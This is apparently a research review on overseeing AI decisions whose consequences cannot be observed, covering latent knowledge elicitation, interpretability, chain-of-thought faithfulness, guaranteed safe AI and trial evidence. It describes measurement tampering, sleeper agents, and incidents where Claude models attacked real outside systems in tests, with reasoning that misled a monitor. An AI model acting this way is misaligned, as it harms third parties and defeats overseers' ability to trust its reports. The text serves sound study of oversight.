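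The reason for the proposal is how much research AI already does. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of the task from a general request while a person supervised. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies could introduce comprehension audits without waiting for those protocols to mature.

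An audit would catch people who approved work they did not understand. But people can understand a change thoroughly and still misjudge its effect, as the Microsoft teams did with most of the ideas they tested.

### Asking an AI for its own forecast

The overseer could also ask a capable AI how many patients would die under the rule, but it is hard to make sure that the answer reflects what the AI actually expects. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond.

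The SmartVault's AI considers many plans and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. It then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to understand. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it still in place.

This is an example of measurement tampering, in which a system makes a measurement look good without achieving the result it is supposed to measure. A hospital system scored on deaths in hospital could do something similar by discharging dying patients. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) offers test problems for methods of detecting such tampering and calls for more and better test problems.

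To predict the false picture correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases:

- A direct translator finds what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
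- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Training may produce either one. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would fit those answers better because it would copy the mistakes.

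The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for better training strategies. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the situations a strategy has to handle. In one, the tampering has replaced the camera feed and controls with a convincing simulation, so nothing people do afterwards reveals the problem. ARC assumes that people already have AI assistants that can "design and conduct experiments", but that a limited computing budget restricts how much these assistants can help. In ARC's worst case, then, even AI-designed tests do not uncover everything the original AI knows.

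### Why feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish honest answers from truthful ones in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an AI receives a weather report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Its answer is truthful if it matches the actual weather, and honest if it matches what the AI considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest AI by rewarding truthful answers.

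They also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee this. For example, suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training. An AI that learns to recognise correct code and one that learns to predict the engineer's labels will receive the same rewards. The two AIs will differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

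The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training and an AI can learn their pattern. To earn the highest possible reward in every situation, the AI must then predict the engineer's labels, including the wrong ones.

The impossibility result applies to training that does not favour one equally capable system over another. It does not show that such training will usually produce a dishonest AI, and it does not rule out feedback based on what happens inside the model. ARC suspected that a solution would have to use a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

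Researchers are still trying new forms of training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with judges of varying quality and tells it how good each judge is. In use, the model has to answer as if an ideal judge were checking. But the training includes no ideal judge, so people cannot directly check whether the model has extrapolated correctly to questions that the best available judge could not answer.

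*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) study models that withhold information. When researchers already know the hidden fact, they can tell whether a method has extracted it. They have no known answer to check a forecast of what a new treatment rule will do.

### An honest forecast can still be wrong

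Even a perfect method of eliciting an AI's forecast would not make the forecast correct. Suppose the hospital is in world B, where the rule would lead to 650 deaths, but the overseer believes the estimate of 400 from the records. The AI's answer then depends on both what it expects and what it reports:

| What the AI expects | Answer if it reports its own forecast | Answer if it reports what the overseer would believe |
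|---|---|---|
| 650 deaths (correct) | 650 | 400 |
| 400 deaths (wrong) | 400 | 400 |

An overseer who hears "400" cannot tell whether the AI is hiding a better forecast or has made the same mistake as the overseer. A guarantee that the AI is honest would rule out only the hidden forecast.

If developers trained the AI only on the hospital's records, a shared mistake would be likely. The records are identical in worlds A and B, so the same training would produce the same AI and the same forecast in both, and that forecast would be wrong in at least one of them. An AI that recognised the ambiguity could report it but could not resolve it from the records.

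The form of the question matters too. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most likely. Suppose an AI assigns a 60% probability to world A and 40% to world B. Its honest answer is 400 deaths, which suggests that the rule would save 100 lives. But the expected number of deaths is:

0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 650 = 500

This is the same as under current practice, so the overseer should ask for the probabilities as well as the best guess, and for the evidence behind them. The records contain no evidence for 60% over any other figure.

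### Must a capable AI understand cause and effect?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives one reason to expect better forecasts from capable systems. It proves that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions across a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

For example, a doctor might move to a ward where patients have received a different treatment. To keep judging patients' risks accurately without retraining, the doctor would have to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could adapt equally well would need similar knowledge.

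The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose an AI flags a group of patients when their average risk of getting worse exceeds 50%, and a researcher wants to know what risk r it assigns to patients on the new ward. The researcher asks it about groups that combine those patients with others who are certain to get worse. If the AI starts flagging the group when 37.5% of its members are certain to get worse, then:

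0.375 + 0.625 × r = 0.5

The AI must therefore put the risk on the new ward at 20%. Richens and Everitt use many mixtures of changes to reconstruct the full causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstruction has errors proportional to the shortfall.

In principle, people could use this method to learn about causes from a capable system without trusting its explanations. But the theorem applies only to an agent that already performs well under a wide range of changes. To confirm that a treatment policy does so, someone would need to know how patients fare when their treatment changes, and the hospital lacks that evidence.

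An AI trained only on the hospital's records would recommend the same treatment in both worlds. If it recommended withholding the drug, it would make a serious mistake in world B, so it would not meet the theorem's condition. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model from training data that contain too little information to identify one.

The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the outcome being judged, such as predicting a patient's risk. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that do affect it, such as choosing a treatment, and a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, which Friedl and colleagues cite, addresses that case. Friedl and colleagues add that the theorem assumes that the agent's goal is known. An AI with an accurate causal model could still tell evaluators what they expect to hear.

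A frontier model can draw on much more than one hospital's records. It may have learned from trials of similar drugs and from studies of how intensive care doctors choose treatments, and these could be good evidence that world B is more likely. An overseer can ask the model which trials and studies support its forecast, then check whether they exist and whether their patients resemble the hospital's.

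## Can interpretability certify that an advanced AI's decisions are safe?

A model's list of supporting studies is more useful if those studies actually influenced its forecast. Interpretability researchers hope to check for such influence inside the network, and some hope to establish that an advanced AI is safe before anyone acts on its decisions. Few people claim that interpretability alone could establish safety, and the best-known proposals differ in what they would certify.

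In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it alongside training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. This goal concerns faults in the model, not the consequences of its decisions. Similarly, a second scan shows whether a tumour has shrunk, but doctors rely on trials to learn whether the drug helps patients live longer.

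In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further and proposed using AI tools to extract what a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that the code meets requirements set by people. Nobody would then have to trust the original network. But any requirement about effects on the outside world would also need a description of that world.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, applies interpretability to the review of government decisions. When an official denies a disability claim, a court can read the stated reasons but cannot check whether they were the real ones. Caputo argues that overseers "could in theory" examine an AI system's actual reasoning, for example to see whether it considered an alternative proposed during a public consultation. Caputo also calls such review "not a magic wand" and notes that a system with the right objectives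 can still fail to achieve them.

### Mechanism, aims and consequences

The word "safe" can refer to three different things that an overseer might want certified:

| What the certificate covers | Example from the hospital | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism:** what the model computes | It compares death rates with and without the drug | Access to the network and experiments that alter its parts |
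| **Aims:** what the model is trying to achieve | It is trying to save lives, not to make the hospital's figures look good | Behaviour and internal activity in situations where good and bad aims would lead to different actions |
| **Consequences:** what acting on the decision will cause | Fewer patients will die | A trial, comparable past cases or a model of the world that people have separate grounds to trust |

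A model could pass an inspection of its mechanism and aims and still give harmful advice. In world B, where clinicians gave the drug to the sickest patients, a model could compare the death rates correctly, sincerely try to save lives, and still recommend a rule that causes 150 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Conversely, a model with bad aims might give excellent medical advice for years because it benefits from people's trust.

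### What people can prove about a network

Developers have all of a network's weights, so they can in principle prove statements about what it computes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this with very small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

The obvious way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that received the most attention. A program could check much of this by comparing numbers two at a time, and there are only 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs.

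*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the method in a general form. A verifier program V takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach:

V(θ, E) ≤ true accuracy

A bad explanation produces a weak guarantee, such as "at least 5% correct", or a proof that takes nearly as long as trying every input. The guarantee is still true, because the program checks the actual weights. The strength of the guarantee and the time the proof takes therefore also measure how good the explanation is.

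The main obstacle is that the explanation leaves out many small irregularities in real networks. These look like noise, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. If 100 irregularities can each shift a score by 0.01, the proof must allow for a shift of 1. If they were random and independent, their combined effect would typically be about 0.1. The researchers suggest that future work might have to accept guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

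Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied compact proofs to small networks that had learned group operations, such as finding the combined effect of two shuffles. Earlier work on those networks shows that an explanation can seem complete when it isn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how one team explained the learned algorithm in 2023 and another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete. Wilson Wu's team then found that both explanations were incomplete.

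These proofs also require a definition of the right answer, which arithmetic provides for a task like finding the largest of four numbers. Hospital records don't define the right answer for the care of a septic patient.

### How much of a large model can people explain?

Researchers usually study large models by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If Sonnet had a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

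Partial coverage makes it hard to show that something dangerous is absent. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving people. Analysts examine 30% of its computations and find nothing. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere and they would have recognised it, the chance that it exists falls only to:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

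With 99% coverage, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. That figure would be too low if training had taught the model to avoid detection, because the mechanism would then be more likely to be in the unexamined part. Barez and colleagues therefore want analysts to state what they covered. Evidence can support the claim "We found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores", but "no deception circuit exists" is a much stronger claim.

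Many analyses also examine a simpler stand-in for the model, a second network trained to reproduce the model's internal activity using features that people can understand. But two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so the stand-in may lack some of the model's mechanisms or contain extra ones. Barez and colleagues conclude that finding no deception in a stand-in is far from a useful guarantee about the original.

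These problems may shrink as the tools improve. In 2025, Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. The review, however, describes the most detailed methods as still impractical for frontier models, and it recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

### Does written reasoning show how a model decided?

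Overseers can avoid some of this difficulty by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. It is much easier to read than a network's internal activity, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checks whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a more charitable explanation for some of these omissions from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a limited computing budget can leave the written reasoning incomplete without making it misleading. Even then, an overseer who needed to know about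 the hint would not learn of it from the written reasoning.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell which steps matter. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer before step a, and Q(s, a) is the chance after it, the step's importance is:

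A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the model twice considered whether it had made a mistake, in almost the same words. One of these steps had no effect, but in the other the model found a sign error, which raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

AI judges that saw only the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but they fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. Extra training helped them a lot when the model's final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. In process supervision, a grader may therefore reward a step that looks careful but had no effect.

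The study used small models and mostly mathematics problems, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. Monitoring may therefore work best on difficult tasks, where the model has to write out much of its reasoning, and less well on easier ones, where it may have computed an answer before writing the first step.

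### From mechanism to aims

Knowing what a model computes does not necessarily reveal its goals. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of a feature that responds to pictures of guns. The feature could help a model plan an attack or recognise one, so whether it is dangerous depends on how the model uses it together with everything else it has learned.

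A scan of a model during ordinary work could also miss a dangerous aim because the aim may not yet be present in the model's activity. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares this to a factory cleaning robot that need not have any plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be thinking about it, but might still seize power if a chance arose.

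Researchers have had some success in finding problems that they knew existed. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave after a particular trigger. Standard behavioural tests missed the problem, but the models' internal activity revealed it. Amodei reports an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. These results show that internal evidence can add to behavioural tests, but not how often the same tools would find a fault that arose by itself, because researchers then have no planted answer to check against. Work on eliciting latent knowledge has the same difficulty.

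### A guarantee about consequences

To prove something about what an AI will cause, people need a description of its surroundings as well as of the AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this explicit. The approach they propose has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
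- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

COOL-MC, the tool behind Gross's sepsis study, worked in a similar way on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned with much more powerful systems, and they think testing alone cannot give enough confidence in them because testers can miss serious faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car's record over a million miles might stop being a good guide to its safety if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive.

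Engineers have made similar progress before. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could test steel and measure loads, so they had good reason to trust the theory for a new bridge.

The hospital example shows what a verifier can do when those reasons are missing. Suppose the specification allows at most 500 deaths per 1,000 patients, the number under current practice, and the AI proposes to withhold the drug from everyone:

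| World model | Deaths under the rule | What the verifier can prove |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 400 | The rule meets the specification |
| World B | 650 | The rule violates it |
| A 90% chance of world A and a 10% chance of world B | 400 or 650 | There is a 10% chance of a violation |
| Every world that fits the records | 200 to 700 | Neither safety nor a violation |

Every proof in the table is valid, and a flawless verifier could not tell the hospital which row to use.

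Dalrymple and colleagues try to prevent false confidence by requiring the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should also allow for more outcomes than are likely. A hospital that followed this advice would use the last row, and the verifier would not certify the rule. That would protect patients in world B, but in world A it would block a rule that saves 100 lives per 1,000 patients until the hospital found evidence that ruled out world B.

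Specifications can raise the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that an AI never take an action likely to harm a person. That requirement needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Under a common definition, harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the requirement itself refers to a counterfactual outcome.

### What would perfect interpretability leave unknown?

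If researchers solved every technical problem and could read exactly what a model computes, predicts and aims for, an overseer could tell whether a forecast was honest, which evidence had shaped it and whether the model had considered hidden confounding.

But an honest forecast can still be wrong. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism about advanced AI, that its outputs pass through the real world, a "huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain", before they have their effects. The essay also points out that some behaviour depends on things outside the network. If a model's entire plan is to open a recipe book and follow the instructions, even someone who understood the network perfectly would need to read the book to know what the model would do.

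In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the harm depended on a fact about the models' surroundings. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected to the real internet, and they broke into outside organisations' systems. If a model had received exactly the same messages from a perfect replica of the internet, it would have performed the same computations and taken the same actions without harming anyone. A complete account of what happened inside the model would therefore be the same in both cases.

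But the models had evidence that should have made them stop. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be probable signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its written reasoning.

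Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, the model said its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and stronger signs of a real system raised that to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much the same as before. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

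In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed it to attack. A correct reading of its reasoning would reveal that assumption, but to find out whether the company had agreed to take part, someone would have to check the test's terms or ask the company.

The incidents also show why overseers should be careful with a model's written reasoning. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake. It flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real.

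Interpretability tools gave some support to the suspicion that the model's statements did not match its internal state. The model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, but for 44 of them its internal activity showed signs that it considered the environment real. But the tool that translated this activity into words can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the evidence only weakly suggestive.

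### If hidden intent is the main danger

A defender of interpretability can accept all this and reply that interpretability was never meant to forecast every consequence. The worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI involve a system that deliberately works against them. If an overseer finds good evidence that a model is planning to disable its monitoring, the overseer can immediately refuse to deploy it, without running a trial or estimating how much damage the plan would do.

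The value of this can be large even if the test is imperfect. Suppose 5% of candidate models have dangerous hidden aims and would cause a disaster 40% of the time, while other models would do so 1% of the time. If a company deployed a candidate without checking its aims, the risk would be:

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%

A perfect test of aims would reduce the risk from an approved model to 1%. A test that caught 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly rejected none would reduce it to about 1.4%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei's brain scan could be worth having long before it could detect every problem.

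The reply is weaker where hidden intent contributes little to the risk. The danger of the sepsis policies comes from confounding and missing data, so even perfect proof that their aims are good would barely reduce it. More capable systems could also cause harm through mistakes made without bad intent, especially if people let them make decisions that affect many others.

The Anthropic incidents fall between these cases. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence, so a search for secret plans could have cleared the models. But the models were reckless, in that they were willing to keep going when they had reason to think they might harm someone. Overseers can look for recklessness without waiting for real harm. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for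 Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct, so its harmful actions may not have been reckless.

An AI with good aims can also help when evidence about consequences is missing. A careful AI could say that it does not know whether a rule would save lives, and recommend a trial or ask permission to stop. In one of Anthropic's replays, researchers told a model it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering its original target was gone. The overseer would still not know what the abandoned action would have caused, but would no longer have to approve it.

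### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, long used by nuclear and aviation engineers, that can combine evidence about the model with evidence about its surroundings. For the hospital, a safety case might use interpretability to argue that the AI follows its stated method, behavioural tests to argue that it is not trying to manipulate its score, and a trial to argue that the treatment rule reduces deaths. Without the trial, even strong evidence for the first two claims would not show that the rule reduces deaths.

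A safety case can also look convincing when the people relying on it do not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) see a growing risk of this as companies work faster and use AI to write their documents. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they have framed it that way.

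The argument must be logically consistent and rest on evidence. It should also agree with what is known from other sources, or explain why it does not. Any simplifications must be "true enough" for the decision. In the hospital's case, one simplification is that clinicians chose patients for the drug as if at random. This might be true enough for deciding whether to pay for a small trial, but to withhold the drug from everyone, the hospital would need good reason to think that any hidden confounding was too weak to reverse the result.

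The same check could have helped with the cybersecurity tests. Their safety depended on a false claim about the test environment, that the models had no internet access. An engineer could have tested the connection in minutes without knowing how the models worked.

Barrett and colleagues also propose that decision-makers complete a personal statement with evidence that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and whether that matters. The researchers tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and it led them to change both the safety argument and the system. They have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

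A hospital making such a safety case could study its own patients, but it would depend on the AI's developer for much of the evidence about how the AI works and what its aims are. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model to build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

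## What evidence can stand in for the missing outcomes, and what do regulators accept?

A hospital with no trial to cite in its safety case can look for other evidence about a decision's effects. Every kind of evidence, including a trial, depends on an assumption that someone has to check separately.

| Evidence | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The participants resemble the people the decision will affect | The effect is rare, takes years or differs elsewhere |
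| Staged release | Harm appears early, while people can still stop | Harm is rare, slow or appears only at full scale |
| Silent running beside human decision-makers | The system will meet similar cases once people act on its advice | The system and the people disagree, because only the people's choice has a result |
| Natural experiment | Something unrelated to the outcome decided who got which treatment | The same event changed something else that matters |
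| Simulator | It responds to new actions as the world would | The new policy creates conditions that nobody has tested |
| Consistency checks | Good answers obey certain logical rules | The answers are consistent but wrong |

In a staged release, a company gives a system to a few people first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from common failures but can miss rare ones. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a first stage with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of revealing no harm, and a full release to a million people would then harm about 100 of them.

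Good early results may also not carry over to a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and the machine lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Silent running, like the AI Clinician's "shadow mode", avoids this risk because nobody acts on the system's advice. It works well for predictions, because the hospital can hide them from doctors and count how many of the patients expected to get worse actually do. It works less well for treatment advice. Suppose the system and the doctors choose the same dose for 800 of 1,000 patients. The other 200 are the only patients whose treatment would change if the hospital adopted the system, but the hospital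 learns only how they did on the doctors' dose.

A readable rule can create a natural experiment. Suppose a hospital's rule gives drug D to patients whose lactate is above 4. Patients with a reading of 3.9 are about as ill as patients with 4.1, but only those with 4.1 get the drug. If 30% of the untreated patients die and 25% of the treated ones, the drug probably explains most of the difference. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It needs many patients close to the threshold and reveals little about patients with a reading of 8. It also fails if staff repeat the test until a patient qualifies. The hospital must also start using the rule before it can make the comparison.

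A small trial can make a simulator more trustworthy by testing its prediction for an action that is rare in the old records.

Consistency checks need no outcomes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested models for contradictions on tasks where people could not easily judge the answers. A strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's history.

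These models are old, but the method still applies. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, and a 2024 follow-up found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But a model that forecast 400 deaths under the hospital's rule, with matching figures for men and women, would pass the consistency check in both of the hospital's possible worlds.

### What trials of AI tutors revealed

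AI tutors are a good test of how much a trial adds to inspection, because anyone can read how they are supposed to work. Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, and the Guided Learning feature in Google's Gemini both ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. A teacher who read both descriptions would have little reason to expect very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied a chatbot at the University of Maryland that drew on course materials. All three measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from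 the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers randomised | 48 classrooms | 53 year groups in 18 middle schools | 30 university instructors |
| How students met the AI | In lessons that teachers built around it | One click away during online practice | As an optional tool on the course website |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
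| Effect | +0.26 SD in mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics | −0.37 SD in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

Much of the difference between the first two trials may come from how students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, pairs of students worked with Gemini as part of the lesson, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. The researchers had expected far less, because voluntary use of such tools is often around 5%. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

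Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial cannot show whether the tutor added anything, because it compared the whole package with ordinary remedial teaching. The conclusion about the tutor's own effect relies on non-experimental estimates from elsewhere.

The Sierra Leone trial also showed that students with higher starting scores benefited more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in starting score, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a student one below would gain about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI had hoped to help weaker students most, and a reader could not have predicted the opposite from the tutor's design. The estimate of the average effect is less precise than the number of students suggests, because each group had 24 classrooms. Its 95% confidence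 interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took part in the final assessment, so about 7% of those enrolled are missing from it.

The Maryland result is harder to believe. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those used it in only one session (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). Across all courses, the estimated effect was −0.29 SD. If only users were harmed, their grades would have had to drop by about 1.9 SD (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 3% of the class.

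Access might have affected students who never opened the tool, for example by changing how their instructors taught. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or marking could also explain much of the result, and the estimate for all courses was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and better evidence that students may ignore a tool they are merely offered. Inspection would have caught one problem. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in tutoring mode, while the others had left it set to give direct answers.

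In a fourth trial, published in November 2026 as *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues let instructors design AI tools for their own classes and randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

The trial found no detectable change in course evaluations or in students' recorded activity, so an overseer who tracked only those would have missed the gain. The instructors had built 33 types of tool, and the trial was too small to show which worked. Another university could let its instructors design their own tools, but it would not know which of these types to copy.

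Without random assignment, even a clear difference can be hard to interpret. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes an Arizona study of Goblins, another AI mathematics tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but the more frequent users may have been more motivated.

### How close do records come to trials?

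Researchers can measure this error by analysing records as if no trial existed and then comparing the answer with a real trial's result. The largest such project in medicine is RCT-DUPLICATE. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce 32 drug trials from US insurance claims. For each trial, they selected patients who would have qualified, compared those who started one treatment with those who started the other, and adjusted for recorded differences.

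| | All 32 trials | 16 that the claims data could imitate closely | 16 that they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

The impressive results in the middle column show that careful work with records can come close to a trial. But Wang and colleagues divided the trials into these groups after seeing the results, and they had chosen trials that claims data had some chance of reproducing. When the records and a trial disagreed, confounding was not always the cause, because the analysis of records sometimes measured something slightly different, such as a medicine's effect in patients who took it less regularly.

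The evidence from online advertising is much less encouraging. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) compared non-experimental estimates with the results of 15 Facebook experiments covering 500 million user observations. In half of the experiments, every non-experimental method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of about three or more.

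Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. Advertisers call the increase an advert causes its "lift". The table gives the median lift at three stages, from early interest, such as viewing a page, to late actions, such as buying something:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
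| Machine-learning adjustment | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Matching similar users | 173% | 176% | 64% |

The better of the two methods still overstated the median effect by a factor of about three to five. Facebook's system shows adverts to people predicted to respond, so those who saw an advert were already more likely to buy. The researchers could not correct for that selection, even with far more data than a hospital has.

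How people came to receive a treatment therefore matters more than the number of records. Records work best when doctors choose between similar drugs for similar patients. Sepsis dosing looks more like advertising, because sicker patients get larger doses.

### Designing decisions that records can judge

Developers can reduce this problem by choosing policies they can test against existing records. Matsson and colleagues did this with their readable treatment policies, which follow the choices doctors make most often for similar patients. They compared these policies with several learned by reinforcement learning. Survival again scored +100 and death −100, and each test set contained 2,297 sepsis patients.

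| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors did | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Always the most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| One of the three most common, in proportion to use | 75.1 | 629 |
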